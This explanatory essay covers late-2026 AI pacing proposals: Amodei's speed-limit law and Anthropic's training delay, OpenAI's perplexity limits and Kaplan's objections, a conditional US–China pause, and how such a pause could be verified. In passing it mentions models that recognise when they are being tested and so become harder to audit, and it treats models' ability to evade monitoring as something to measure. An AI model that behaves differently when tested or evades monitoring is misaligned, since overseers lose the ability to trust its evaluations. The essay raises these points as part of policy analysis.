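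METR's critical review in October is some evidence against the charge that Anthropic has captured it. The objection that METR lacks authority is harder to answer, because METR can publish criticism but cannot order Anthropic to delay a model, and Anthropic controls how much METR sees.

Karpf calls the plan self-regulation, which is not quite fair, because Amodei asked governments to require other companies to match Anthropic's commitment and wanted government support for limits on progress. Under his plan, evaluators are supposed to check whether companies are keeping their promises, and governments are supposed to require every company by law to keep them. By the end of September, only the evaluation had begun. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported that the White House was considering whether to turn the Accord into binding regulation. Until a government does so,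 each company decides how fast to go and can dismiss its evaluators.

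## Speed limits and a delayed model: the plan of November 2026

Amodei wrote on 30 November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, that stopping or pausing AI development is "both infeasible and undesirable". This is the sentence in Anthropic's publications most directly relevant to the claim attributed to Veja. An article from earlier in November could not have reflected it, but Amodei's September essay had already ruled out a halt, and he introduced the November sentence with "I continue to think".

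He gave three reasons: authoritarian states must not build AI first, AI will bring great benefits, and he believes companies can build it safely. These mainly explain why he thinks a pause would be undesirable. The word "infeasible" makes more sense given the obstacles Favaro and Clark described in June, such as the difficulty of detecting a secret training run.

The concern about authoritarian states counts against a pause that excludes China, so it doesn't rule out the worldwide pause that Amodei backed on 6 December. The other two reasons apply to any pause but are weaker. A temporary pause only delays the benefits of AI, and someone who believes AI can be made safe might still want a pause to do the work of making it safe.

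Amodei added an exception in brackets, saying that if Anthropic ever came to believe that AI could not be built safely, "we would stop". This is firmer than the company's prediction in June that it would pause if others verifiably did, because it doesn't depend on rivals. However, Amodei named no test or evidence that would change the company's mind, and Anthropic would decide for itself whether that point had been reached. The exception also requires a conclusion about AI in general, so a single dangerous model would not trigger it, since Anthropic could fix that model and carry on.

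Most of the essay is about slowing down, which Amodei thought necessary "at this most treacherous stretch of the journey". He proposed a US federal law and listed what Anthropic had already done on its own.

### Five principles for a federal law

Amodei called his proposal an early outline. According to *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* (Parekh, 2026), the law would apply only to companies at or near the frontier, which partly answers the charge of regulatory capture, in which a company seeks rules that keep smaller rivals out.

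The law would first require a company to assess the risks of a new frontier model, including its alignment and security, each time the company began to train the model or use it internally. The company would also have to disclose serious incidents the model caused. Anthropic had long supported such assessments for models on sale. Requiring them earlier would also cover models never meant for release, like the OpenAI model behind the attack on Hugging Face.

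Testing and auditing would become mandatory. Government agencies or government-licensed organisations would test every frontier model. The government could block a model's release, training or internal use if the model posed an unacceptable risk to the public. Amodei wanted a well-defined administrative process for this, so that officials could not make arbitrary or secret decisions.

Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, supported the power to block models but doubted that any process could keep contested judgements out of those decisions. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026), he wrote that such disputes seem "intractable to avoid" at the current state of risk assessment. For example, an official could have cited the low risk estimate in METR's October review of Anthropic to allow a model, or the review's doubts about the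 evidence to block it.

The plan would require every frontier company to have embedded evaluators, which Anthropic had accepted voluntarily in September. This partly answers Karpf's objection that bank supervisors are effective because they have legal backing.

The *speed limit* is new. Amodei described recursive self-improvement as a spectrum. At one end are mundane jobs that AI companies have used models for over the years, such as writing code that filters data. At the other is full recursive self-improvement, which he thought might soon be possible and would be dangerous for any company to attempt. The law therefore needs a line between the two, and he proposed a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days during which a company could not use a significantly more capable new model to improve the capabilities of future ones. A qualified agency could later lengthen the wait substantially. Parekh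 thought this was the first such proposal from the head of a frontier AI company.

Under the last principle, which Amodei called pacing the frontier, the law would stop a company from training or deploying a model that crossed a capability threshold unless its safety and security had improved to match. Lifland would rather cap the computing power that companies may use for AI research. A cap would slow harmless research as well, but officials can count chips more easily than they can judge whether safety has kept up with capability.

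The power to block training is the closest the plan comes to a pause. AIAIAI.FYI's *Anthropic delays its next AI model* (2026), relaying a Bloomberg report, said that Amodei wanted the US government to be able to halt the development of advanced AI temporarily. That description is fair. The plan would create a national version of the option Anthropic had asked for in June. If several companies reached a threshold that none of them could safely cross, the law would stop them all until one could. But Amodei did not ask the government to use the power now, and a US law could not stop a laboratory in China.

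### State laws and liability

American states have so far led the regulation of AI, and some politicians want a federal law to override state laws (*preemption*). Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Amodei argued a federal law should be mainly "a floor rather than a ceiling". States could then set stricter rules in most areas.

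This goes further than *Policy on the AI Exponential*, in which Amodei opposed preemption unless Congress passed a law at least as strong as Anthropic's own framework. Such a law could have replaced state rules on the specific safety functions it covered, while states kept control of matters such as child safety. By November he wanted states to be free to add to the federal rules even on most safety questions.

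He also wanted to keep existing *tort liability*, the rules under which people can sue a company that harms them through carelessness. He thought that obeying the new law should not protect a company from such suits, and that lawsuits could not replace regulation. Mowshowitz, who criticised much of the essay, strongly agreed on both points, and would allow preemption only for the specific matters that a federal law already covers. Lawsuits are limited because courts award damages after the harm, and no company could pay for a catastrophe.

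### What Anthropic did on its own

Amodei presented the company's own measures as first steps towards following the law he proposed. The measure that made the most headlines was Anthropic's decision to delay *pretraining* its next generation of models by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text from a very large collection of data. Amodei said that no safety or security incident had caused the delay. Johnson (2026) reported in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* that the company wanted time to protect the next model's weights against theft and to improve its alignment, and would wait longer if its progress by January was not good enough.

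Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research aimed at making future models more capable. Safety and security researchers can use the model immediately. Amodei called the wait an experiment and said it might grow longer.

Anthropic had moved dozens of technical staff from its main capability teams to alignment, security and safeguards in recent months. *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) reported that more than 100 others were now following, including several of the most senior people in capabilities research. The company had also found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems, many with the help of its own models. That number is weak evidence of how secure the systems now are, because it doesn't distinguish serious flaws from trivial ones or show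 how many remain.

The transfers may matter more than the delay because they directly change how much effort goes into safety, and senior staff who leave capabilities research are hard to replace quickly. However, Anthropic did not say what share of its researchers or computing power the change represents.

### Whether the delay is a pause

Several outlets used the word "pause" on 30 November, but not all of them were describing the same thing. ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) used "delay" instead. Anthropic had put off training its next model, but AIAIAI.FYI wrote that it had put off *releasing* it. Nolan's (2026) headline, *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, also referred to the release.

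The company did pause releases, as Eadicicco reported, but that was a separate decision about new frontier models in general. It will last until Anthropic's misuse classifiers, programs that detect attempts to use a model for harm, have improved. The measures stop different things:

| Measure | What stops | What can continue |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining delay | The first training stage of the next generation, until January at the earliest | Research, and further training of existing models |
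| Release pause | General release of new frontier models | Training and internal use |
| 14-day wait | Use of a new model to make later ones more capable | The same research with older models, and safety work with the new one |

The pretraining delay is better described as pacing than as a pause, because Anthropic chose the length itself, gave a provisional end date and continued its other research. It is still the part of the plan closest to a pause in the sense of the June report, since the company is not starting on a more capable generation for at least six weeks. It would start to look like a pause if Anthropic kept extending it past January. Even then, it could not be the global pause in the claim about Veja, because it did not require other companies to do anything.

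Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Lifland's group put the delay into its forecasting model and found that dangerous capabilities would arrive only two or three days later, though he thought the true figure was slightly higher. Both can be right, because Amodei was describing what Anthropic would give up, while Lifland was estimating how much everyone else would benefit. Rivals and Anthropic's own researchers keep working during those six weeks, so the model that starts training in January may be better than the November version would have been.

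### What a waiting period would change

A simple calculation gives the largest effect that a waiting period might have on a single generation. Suppose, purely as an illustration, that a company needs 120 days to develop each generation of models, and that the wait is added in full:

| Waiting period | Length of one generation | Increase | Generations per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 120 days | – | 3.0 |
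| 14 days | 134 days | 12% | 2.7 |
| 60 days | 180 days | 50% | 2.0 |
| 90 days | 210 days | 75% | 1.7 |

On these assumptions, Anthropic's own 14-day wait would slow the company slightly, while the 60 to 90 days that Amodei recommends for the law would slow the industry a great deal. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026), a Reuters report, attributed the difference to pressure from investors to keep up in the race.

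The true effect would be smaller, mainly because the company can continue its research with the previous model during the wait. It loses only the extra speed that the new model would have given it. If the new model makes research 25% faster, 14 days of work with the old model would have taken 11.2 days with the new one, so a 14-day wait delays research by 2.8 days. On the same assumption, a 60-day wait delays it by 12 days and a 90-day wait by 18.

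Companies could shrink the effect further. One that normally tests a new model for two weeks before its researchers use it would lose no time from a 14-day wait. The proposed legal limit covers only models with "significantly greater capabilities", so a company might advance through many steps that are each too small to count as significant. It also isn't always clear what counts as research aimed at improving capabilities. An engineer who uses the new model to speed up training software is arguably doing ordinary maintenance, but the next model will benefit.

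The best argument for a waiting period is that it would have little effect at today's pace of AI development but a strong one in the runaway that Amodei wants to prevent. If a generation took 30 days instead of 120, a 60-day wait would triple its length. Even if AI could do everything else instantly, a 60-day rule would limit a loop in which each model helps build the next to about six rounds a year, while a 14-day rule would allow 26.

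Lifland's estimates allow for some of this. In his group's model, a 60-to-90-day wait would postpone the full automation of AI research by about two months, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about three and a half to five. A 14-day wait, kept up throughout, would postpone them by about two weeks and four weeks respectively. These figures are medians of wide distributions. For the longer wait, Lifland also generously assumed that the rule started in January 2027 and covered every small improvement.

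### The criticism that the plan is too weak

Lifland called the essay a step in the right direction, "but not far enough". Amodei believes that the right choices can make the risks of AI "very small". Lifland's group thinks that reducing the risks that much would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead over China, and so would probably need an international agreement. The group wants to pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and then negotiate. Lifland still welcomed the 14-day wait, partly because it would let Anthropic practice a technique it might later need on a larger scale.

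The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström was much harsher in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026). He supposed that six more generations of Claude would follow before AI became impossible to stop. Six 14-day waits would then gain 84 days. He acknowledged that this figure was optimistic because it assumed no progress during the waits. Lifland's estimates suggest that the real gain would be a few weeks.

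Häggström's main objection was moral. Amodei wants a waiting period of 60 to 90 days but will not adopt one until competitors have to do the same. In Häggström's view, a company on course to destroy the world should take any chance to delay the disaster, whatever its rivals do. The argument has force if Anthropic's own models are the likely cause of the disaster. Amodei would reply that a less careful company would take the lead, but that reply is weaker for a waiting period than for a pause. If the 25% in the illustration is about right, a 60-day wait would set Anthropic back 12 days per generation, much less than the six weeks it had just given up voluntarily.

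Mowshowitz criticized the strategy behind the plan. Amodei calls this strategy a "Race to the Top". The idea is that Anthropic shows responsible practices are possible, and competition for staff and customers pushes other companies to copy them. Amodei admitted that this works better for a leading company, and that being ahead also speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz replied that Anthropic is therefore running two races, one to superintelligence and one to better safety, and drawing others into both. He considers this a bad bargain because he finds even Anthropic's own safety standard "woefully inadequate". He also pointed out that, by Amodei's own account, a company can influence the others from second place.

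Amodei has some evidence for his side. OpenAI promised evaluators employee-like access the same day he proposed it, although it later delivered less. That suggests other companies will copy a practice that puts little burden on them. It is still unknown whether any will copy one that slows them down, and none had announced its own waiting period by early December.

### OpenAI's proposed limits

OpenAI published its own plan, *People must remain in control of the future*, on the same day. In it, Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, argued for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. The limits would loosen as safety methods and human abilities improved, and a company would have to show that it had sufficient safeguards before passing each one. Altman and Brockman also wrote that OpenAI would rather never build superintelligence than give up humanity's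 control over its future. Like Amodei's exception, this is a promise to forgo the technology under a condition that the company itself would judge.

Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, noted that Altman and Brockman did not say where the first limit should be, who would check that companies kept to it, or what would happen to one that did not. The Canadian education researcher Stephen Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, called Altman and Brockman's text a fancy "way of saying there are no limits".

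OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had been more specific eight days earlier. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), he proposed that developers compare their models by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text.

A language model reads text in fragments called tokens and assigns a probability to each possible next token. If it gave the correct token a probability *p*, its loss on that token is −ln *p*, which is small when *p* is close to 1. The average over a long text is the model's loss, *L*, and its perplexity is e^*L*. A perplexity of 2 means that the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens. The measure applies to a model after pretraining, before the later stages that teach it to follow instructions or solve problems.

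OpenAI measures its models' loss on some of its own code, which it keeps out of the training data. According to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026), the loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, and models began to solve open mathematical problems when it reached about 0.76. If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as is usual, perplexity fell from about 2.7 to 2.1. Pachocki expected further transformative abilities at a loss of 0.68 to 0.70, though he did not know what they would be. He also expected models to become harder to audit at that level, because they would more often recognise that they were being tested.

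Pachocki therefore wanted developers to agree on a first limit and not cross it until they had reached a concrete milestone in monitoring AI, such as a successor to reading a model's written reasoning. His proposal is more definite than the text by Altman and Brockman, and it answers part of Downes's criticism. It also resembles Amodei's thresholds, except that Amodei wants a law while Pachocki wants an agreement among companies, which could conflict with competition law.

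A limit in that range might soon matter. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, METR's Cotra and Denain (2026) found that OpenAI's loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after February 2026, seven times as fast. At the newer rate, a developer would get from 0.76 to 0.70 in less than five months, compared with almost three years at the older rate. Some of the acceleration could be a measurement artefact, since OpenAI acknowledged that it had little test data.

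### Kaplan's objections to perplexity

Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published the company's own loss curve, praised Pachocki for sharing data that AI companies usually keep secret, and offered to collaborate on shared measures. But he saw three drawbacks in basing a limit on loss.

The most important is that loss does not register what a model gains from reinforcement learning, which comes after pretraining. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary, lists Kaplan's examples from OpenAI. The last column is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index:

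| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4.5 has the lowest loss of the four, but o1 and o3 score well above it. A loss limit of 0.90 would have blocked GPT-4.5 but allowed the two more capable models. Three versions of Claude Sonnet show the same pattern on a smaller scale, with index scores of 130, 133 and 140 at almost the same loss. Mowshowitz (2026) had similarly argued in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that pretraining hardly improved between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, so nearly all the progress in between came from later stages.

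Kaplan also objected that developers can shift the number without changing what a model can do, for example by changing the format of the test. Comparing companies is harder still, because each tests its models on its own code. Kaplan thought outsiders could compare how fast the curves fall, but not their values. Davidmanheim (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but...*, a post on the forum LessWrong, that Anthropic's models split words into more tokens than OpenAI's do. The last piece of a word is usually easy to guess, so the extra tokens lower the average loss and would make Anthropic look closer to a fixed limit than it is. Measuring loss per character would solve this, but the companies would still need a common test text that none of them had used in training.

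Finally, Kaplan warned that a cap on pretraining would push companies to do more reinforcement learning instead, which "may be a more dangerous path". The insiders Mills interviewed had a similar worry about reinforcement learning.

A cap might still slow progress considerably. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov compared models that had the same perplexity and whose weights anyone can download. Their capability scores rose 52% as fast as those of the best downloadable models overall (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%). If the leading companies' models behave the same way, a cap on perplexity could at most halve the speed of progress. Ivanov was unsure that they would, especially once companies had no other way to improve their models.

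Pachocki wanted limits based on perplexity "and other measurements", while Kaplan's objections are strongest against a limit based on loss alone. The two therefore agree on more than their exchange suggests, and differ mainly over how much weight to give loss. Kaplan would also track overall capability, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. These are more closely related to the dangers than loss is, but they are harder to measure, as METR's uncertainty about the speedup at Anthropic showed.

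Whichever measure the companies choose, someone outside them would have to confirm the results. According to The Rupture Brief, neither of OpenAI's texts named an outside verifier. Kaplan suggested that embedded evaluators could check the results.

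## A global pause that includes China, and how it could be checked

Late on Sunday 6 December, six days after he called a pause "infeasible and undesirable", Amodei wrote on X that he would support one on certain terms. Yang (杨, 2026), in *Anthropic CEO：除非全球一起暂停AI研发，否则我们也不停*, reported his view that neither Anthropic nor the American AI industry should pause alone. But he wrote that if a pause were "truly global", with China taking part and others able to verify it, "yes, we should do it". The News International's *Anthropic CEO’s global AI pause proposal draws response from China* (2026) quoted the passage, in which he also called the chances of such a pause "very low", particularly of keeping it in place for long, but said "we should try".

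News reports of the post don't mention how long the pause would last, what would trigger it, how to decide when to end it, what body would check it, or what Anthropic would do to bring it about. Amodei was discussing whether such a pause would be right and did not put forward a plan for one.

Editors drew nearly opposite headlines from these sentences. Andrade's headline for Veja led with support for a worldwide pause, while Yang's translates roughly as "unless the whole world pauses AI research together, we won't stop either". Both are defensible because the post contains both a refusal and a conditional agreement. AsiaOne's headline for a Reuters report, *Anthropic CEO says US should only pause AI development if China does* (2026), came closest to including both.

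### The slowdown Amodei thinks more realistic

Amodei expected more from a global slowdown without a formal pause. In AsiaOne's account, democracies would adopt controls at home, along with security and export measures that hold China back. China would limit its own development because AI threatens the Communist Party.

The South Korean news site iNews24 (2026), in *美만 AI 개발 멈춰선 안 돼*, listed the measures in more detail. They include controls on chip exports, tighter security at research sites and a crackdown on *distillation*, or training a model on the outputs of a stronger one, which lets a company catch up without the best chips. Amodei also wanted international talks to limit military uses of AI, such as developing lethal biological weapons.

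Apart from those talks, none of these measures needs China's consent, so nobody would have to check whether China was keeping a promise. That is an advantage over a pause, but the measures give Chinese officials little reason to trust the country proposing a pause.

News outlets disagree about what Amodei thought would gain extra time. EconoTimes' *Amodei Says AI Slowdown Needs Coordination Among Major Powers* (2026) reported that the broader measures could provide one or two extra years for safety work in an optimistic scenario, with a smaller chance of more. AsiaOne attributed "at least an extra year or two" to a global pause. EconoTimes is probably right, because iNews24 also tied the figure to the broader measures and Amodei had used nearly the same phrase in September about slowing down.

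### Whether the post contradicts the November essay

The two texts barely conflict over whether a pause is feasible. Something very unlikely to succeed is close to infeasible, and a person can, without contradiction, want to try something they think will probably fail.

They do conflict over whether a pause is desirable. In November Amodei gave three reasons against a pause and made no exception for a global one. Including China would address only one of those reasons. Yet a week later he wrote that "we should do it".

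In November he was probably thinking of the pause that some people were then demanding, in which American companies would pause without a treaty, but that is not what he wrote.

In June, Anthropic said it expected to slow down or pause if other frontier developers verifiably did so, and it never withdrew that position. The December post is closer to that position than to the November sentence, although Amodei named China, wrote "should" where the company had written "expect", and gave his estimate of the odds. The post is best read as a correction of the November sentence.

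### Replies from Beijing, London and Washington

China responded officially at a news briefing on Tuesday 8 December. Asked about Amodei's comments, the foreign ministry spokeswoman Mao Ning called for a global governance framework "based on broad consensus" and for measures to prevent AI "from getting out of control". The ministry also wanted "genuine multilateralism", a phrase Chinese diplomats generally use for arrangements in which all states have a voice, rather than rules set by Washington and its allies. In the remarks that The News International quoted, Mao neither accepted nor rejected a pause.

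The tone was milder than in September. Chinese officials had then dismissed Amodei's first essay as fearmongering, according to The News International's *China hits back at Anthropic CEO's AI slowdown call* (2026). The state-backed Global Times called it a "Cold War playbook" aimed at curbing China's AI, as The Straits Times' *China’s Global Times blasts Anthropic’s calls to slow AI* (2026) reported. (The News International attributed the official reply to the foreign ministry, whereas Stan (2026), in *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*, attributed one to the commerce ministry.)

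Beijing had been angry mostly about the chip proposals. Amodei had asked Washington not to sell China powerful AI chips or the equipment to make them, and to crack down on smuggling and on remote access to data centres abroad. He still wanted chip controls in December. A spokeswoman's careful answer to one question is therefore weak evidence that China has changed its position.

Britain has made the most visible attempt at an international agreement. On 30 November, the day Amodei's second essay appeared, Prime Minister Andy Burnham told a parliamentary committee that countries must agree that humans always keep control of AI. He wants the G20, a group of large economies that includes both the United States and China, to adopt a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety during Britain's presidency in 2027. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) set out four guardrails:

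- AI does what people want, and they can tell when it goes wrong and step in.
- Developers are open about the risks and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check how developers manage those risks.
- The public can be confident that AI serves good ends, such as science and medicine, and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

Burnham relied on a letter from the UK AI Security Institute, quoted in part in The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). The institute believed, while "highly uncertain", that AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee them. It also found "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems.

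Burnham spoke to Amodei two days before the hearing. Amodei has since supported the British effort, and Yang quoted him as saying that no single company or country could do this work alone.

None of the four guardrails is a pause. The compact could still help with one, because a pause would need independent checks on developers. But the leaders' summit is not until November 2027, and Burnham acknowledged that the world could not wait that long. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reported that his government would put this agreement ahead of a British AI law, despite pressure from parliament for stronger oversight at home.

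*«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI* (Enikos, 2026), a Greek summary of a Politico article, lists American reservations, Chinese ambitions and pressure from technology companies among the obstacles to the plan, which its headline calls a "coalition of the willing". Such a coalition could agree on safety standards without the two leading AI powers, but it could not achieve the pause Amodei described.

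Amodei's condition names China, but a global pause also needs US consent, which President Trump has publicly refused. He told the UN General Assembly in the autumn that he would resist attempts to rein in what he calls "super intelligence". His stated reason is that restrictions would give China an edge. Burnham spoke at the Assembly a few hours after Trump and offered Britain as an "honest broker", according to Hits Radio's *Burnham says AI safety should be an issue for governments*.

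### The argument for waiting for China

Trump and Amodei want different policies, but they share much of an argument. Set out in steps, it runs:

1. A country that pauses alone loses its lead.
2. Its rivals would not stop just because it had.
3. A rival's lead is worse than the risk of going on.
4. So the United States should pause only if China does too.

The claim about losing the lead is open to question. *America First*, an essay on the newsletter site Substack, assumes that only one country can produce a frontier model and considers whether the United States could therefore slow down by itself. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* argues that an American slowdown would also slow China, because Chinese companies would have less capable American models to draw on.

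This is an awkward objection for Amodei, who wants a crackdown on distillation because Chinese companies learn from American models. The more they depend on those models, the more an American pause would slow them down. Suppose China is six months behind and half of its progress comes from copying American models. If those models stopped improving, China would progress at half speed and need twelve months to catch up.

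The trailing country would still catch up eventually. A country that uses up its lead on an early pause also can't use it to pause later, when the models may be more dangerous and a few months of caution may matter more. So the claim is right about a long pause by one country but too strong for a pause of a few months.

Amodei's own post contains the best objection to the claim that rivals would not stop. If AI threatens the Communist Party's hold on power, Chinese leaders have a reason to restrain it whatever the United States does. The AI Futures Project thinks it may be good to start with American regulation and extend it into an international agreement, rather than wait for one.

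Goldstein was more doubtful. He thought China's interest in security safeguards served largely to reduce the American lead, and that Beijing was determined to erase the American advantage in computing power. Nobody can settle this yet because neither government has tried pausing. Chinese officials could also make the same argument about the United States. Of the two countries' leaders, only the American has publicly promised to resist limits.

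The argument depends mostly on the claim that a rival's lead is worse than the risk of continuing to develop AI. In September Amodei wrote that a Chinese lead would pose "grave danger" to the United States and the world. In a policy paper on two scenarios for 2028, Anthropic also insisted that democracies, not authoritarian regimes, must lead in developing AI.

If one country paused alone, it would remove only part of the risk of a model beyond anyone's control, because its rival's laboratories would keep working. This weakens the objection to Amodei that such a model is equally dangerous whichever country builds it and that, if the risk is large, avoiding disaster matters more than avoiding second place.

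Whether a lone American pause is better than going on depends on how much it would cut the risk of a catastrophic loss of control, how much it would raise the chance of a Chinese lead, and how bad that lead would be. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose the pause would cut the risk of catastrophe from 10% to 8% and raise the chance of a Chinese lead by 50 percentage points. The pause is then worse overall if a Chinese lead is more than one twenty-fifth as bad as the catastrophe (0.02 ÷ 0.50). If the pause cut the risk to 2% instead, a Chinese lead would have to be more than about one sixth as bad for the pause to be worse.

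The answer therefore depends less on how dangerous AI is than on how much of the danger a unilateral pause would remove. It also depends on how bad a Chinese lead in AI would be, and a reader in Brazil might reasonably disagree with an American chief executive about that.

The argument is fairly strong against a long pause by the United States alone, but it is no reason to reject a joint one. If each side could be sure the other had stopped, neither would lose ground by stopping.

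### Why detection matters

A simple game shows how much depends on checking. Two countries each decide whether to pause or to continue in secret. The numbers are illustrative, and higher is better. Each cell gives country A's result first:

| | B pauses | B continues |
|---|---|---|
| A pauses | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| A continues | 4, 0 | 2, 2 |

Without checking, A does better by continuing, whatever B does. A gets 4 instead of 3 if B pauses, and 2 instead of 0 if B continues. The same is true for B, so both continue and get 2 each, although they would get 3 each if both paused. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

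Now suppose that inspectors detect a secret programme with probability *p*, and that detection sends both countries back to racing, for 2 each. A country that cheats can expect

2*p* + 4(1 − *p*) = 4 − 2*p*.

Pausing honestly gives 3, while cheating gives 4 − 2*p* on average, where *p* is the chance that inspectors catch it. Pausing honestly is therefore better only if *p* is above one half, so inspectors can deter cheating without being perfect.

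How good that is depends on the other numbers:

| Assumption | Detection probability needed |
|---|---|
| As above | 50% |
| A successful cheat gets 10, not 4 | 87.5% |
| False alarms end an honest pause 20% of the time | 60% |
| Both countries think racing is worth 0, not 2 | 25% |

In June Anthropic described the incentive to quietly defect as "enormous". If that is right, the row with a prize of 10 is the more realistic one, and weak inspections would not be enough.

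By contrast, the more both governments fear an uncontrolled race, the less checking they need. A government that expected to lose control of its own secret model might value successful cheating at less than 3, and would then have no reason to cheat. Evidence about the dangers could therefore partly replace verification, which is one argument for the British approach of starting with shared information about risks.

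Inspectors also need to find a secret programme quickly. If they have a 10% chance of finding it each month, it takes them seven months to have a better-than-even chance of having found it. A cheat who needed only three months would finish undetected about 73% of the time.

### What inspectors could look at

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that works on the risks of superintelligence, designed an agreement to go with such checks. A coalition led by the United States and China would restrict the scale of AI training and ban dangerous research, but people could still use today's safe applications. The researchers made verification central to the agreement because the parties would not trust each other.

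The fullest technical survey, *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) by Mauricio Baker and colleagues, describes six largely independent approaches to verification: security features built into chips, two kinds of monitoring device attached to chips, and three that rely on people, such as whistleblower programmes. Many of the devices either do not exist yet or have not been tested against someone determined to cheat.

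Checks on a pause would naturally start with chips, because a frontier model needs many thousands of them and few companies can make the best ones. Goldstein named Nvidia, AMD and Intel as the leading designers and Taiwan's TSMC as the dominant manufacturer. Inspectors could begin with the factories' output, register an owner and address for every chip, and make random visits to count them.

A trusted server could also check roughly where a chip is. The server sends the chip a coded challenge, the chip signs its answer with a secret key stored inside it, and the server times the reply. No signal travels faster than light, so an answer that arrives within one millisecond of the challenge being sent must come from less than 150 kilometres away.

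A register would miss smuggled chips, chips that changed hands before it began, and the output of any factory that inspectors could not enter. The export controls Amodei prefers make the pause he would accept harder to check, because they encourage smuggling and push China to build its own chip industry. Both add to the number of chips that outsiders have not counted.

Still, the register would not have to list every chip. Suppose a frontier training run uses 100,000 chips for three months. A cheat with 10,000 hidden chips would need 30 months for the same run, and one with 50,000 would need six. Better training methods would shorten those times, so a hidden stock too small to matter in the first year of a pause might be large enough by the third. This may be part of why Amodei doubted that a pause would last.

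Electricity use can be checked without a country's cooperation. A modern AI chip, with its cooling and networking, draws very roughly 1.5 kilowatts, so 100,000 of them need about 150 megawatts, as much as more than 100,000 American homes. The substations and cooling equipment for a site that size are visible in satellite images. A site with 1,000 chips is much less likely to stand out, because it uses no more power than many factories, and a developer could spread its training over several such sites, though the training would be slower.

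Power use also can't show what the chips are being used for. During a pause, companies would keep running existing models for their customers, so their data centres would stay busy. A developer could hide forbidden training among that ordinary work.

Inspectors inside the building can do better because they can count the chips, trace the cables between them, read the logs and question the staff. But they see only the sites that a government has declared or someone else has discovered, and staff can delete files in minutes, faster than anyone could dispose of a missile. Companies and armed forces would also resist letting a rival's inspectors near their secrets. Anthropic now hosts embedded evaluators, which shows that outsiders can work inside a laboratory, but Anthropic invited them, and a developer secretly breaking the pause would not.

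Whistleblowers can report some of what inspectors miss, because the people who work at a secret site know it exists. An agreement could offer them rewards, legal protection and asylum. This works less well in a country that punishes leaks severely, and a lack of reports doesn't prove compliance. Whistleblowing may also become less effective over time, because fewer people need to know about any given project as AI takes over more of the research.

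The most direct evidence comes from the computation itself. A developer could save snapshots of a model at regular intervals and log the data and code used between them. An inspector would pick an interval at random, rerun it from the first snapshot and check whether the result matched the next one.

Inspectors can rerun relatively few of the logged stretches and still have a good chance of catching a false one. If 1% of the stretches are false, rerunning 69 gives an even chance of catching at least one, and rerunning 300 raises the chance to 95%. But the method tests only what is in the log. It needs tamper-resistant hardware to show that the log covers everything the chips did, and it can't check chips that inspectors haven't found.

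Reinforcement learning could also be hard to detect, because most of its computation goes into generating answers, as it does when a model serves customers. Kaplan's figures suggest that much of the recent progress came from this stage, so a check designed to catch pretraining could pass a company whose models were still improving quickly.

Combining methods helps a lot if a cheat has to defeat each one separately. Four methods that each have a 20% chance of catching a violation have a 59% chance of catching it together, which is above the threshold in the basic game. But one trick can defeat several methods at once. An undeclared site full of smuggled chips escapes the register, the inspectors and the logs, so only power monitoring, espionage or whistleblowers could reveal it.

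Nobody could therefore meet Amodei's condition today, even if China and the United States agreed to stop. *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, a Substack essay, argues optimistically that suitable tools would let both countries slow down without naively trusting each other. Governments can prepare these tools before agreeing to a pause. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, recommends that the United States use its AI dialogue with China to write joint guidelines and prepare verification measures. The Center for American Progress, another think tank, suggested a working group in which each side would explain how it uses testing and restrictions to pace development.

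### The comparison with missiles

In June, Anthropic cited the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty as a precedent. The United States and the Soviet Union signed it in 1987 and gave up all their ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. By 1991 they had destroyed 2,692 of them. Each country sent inspectors to the other's bases at short notice, and for 13 years each kept a team at the gates of one of the other's missile plants.

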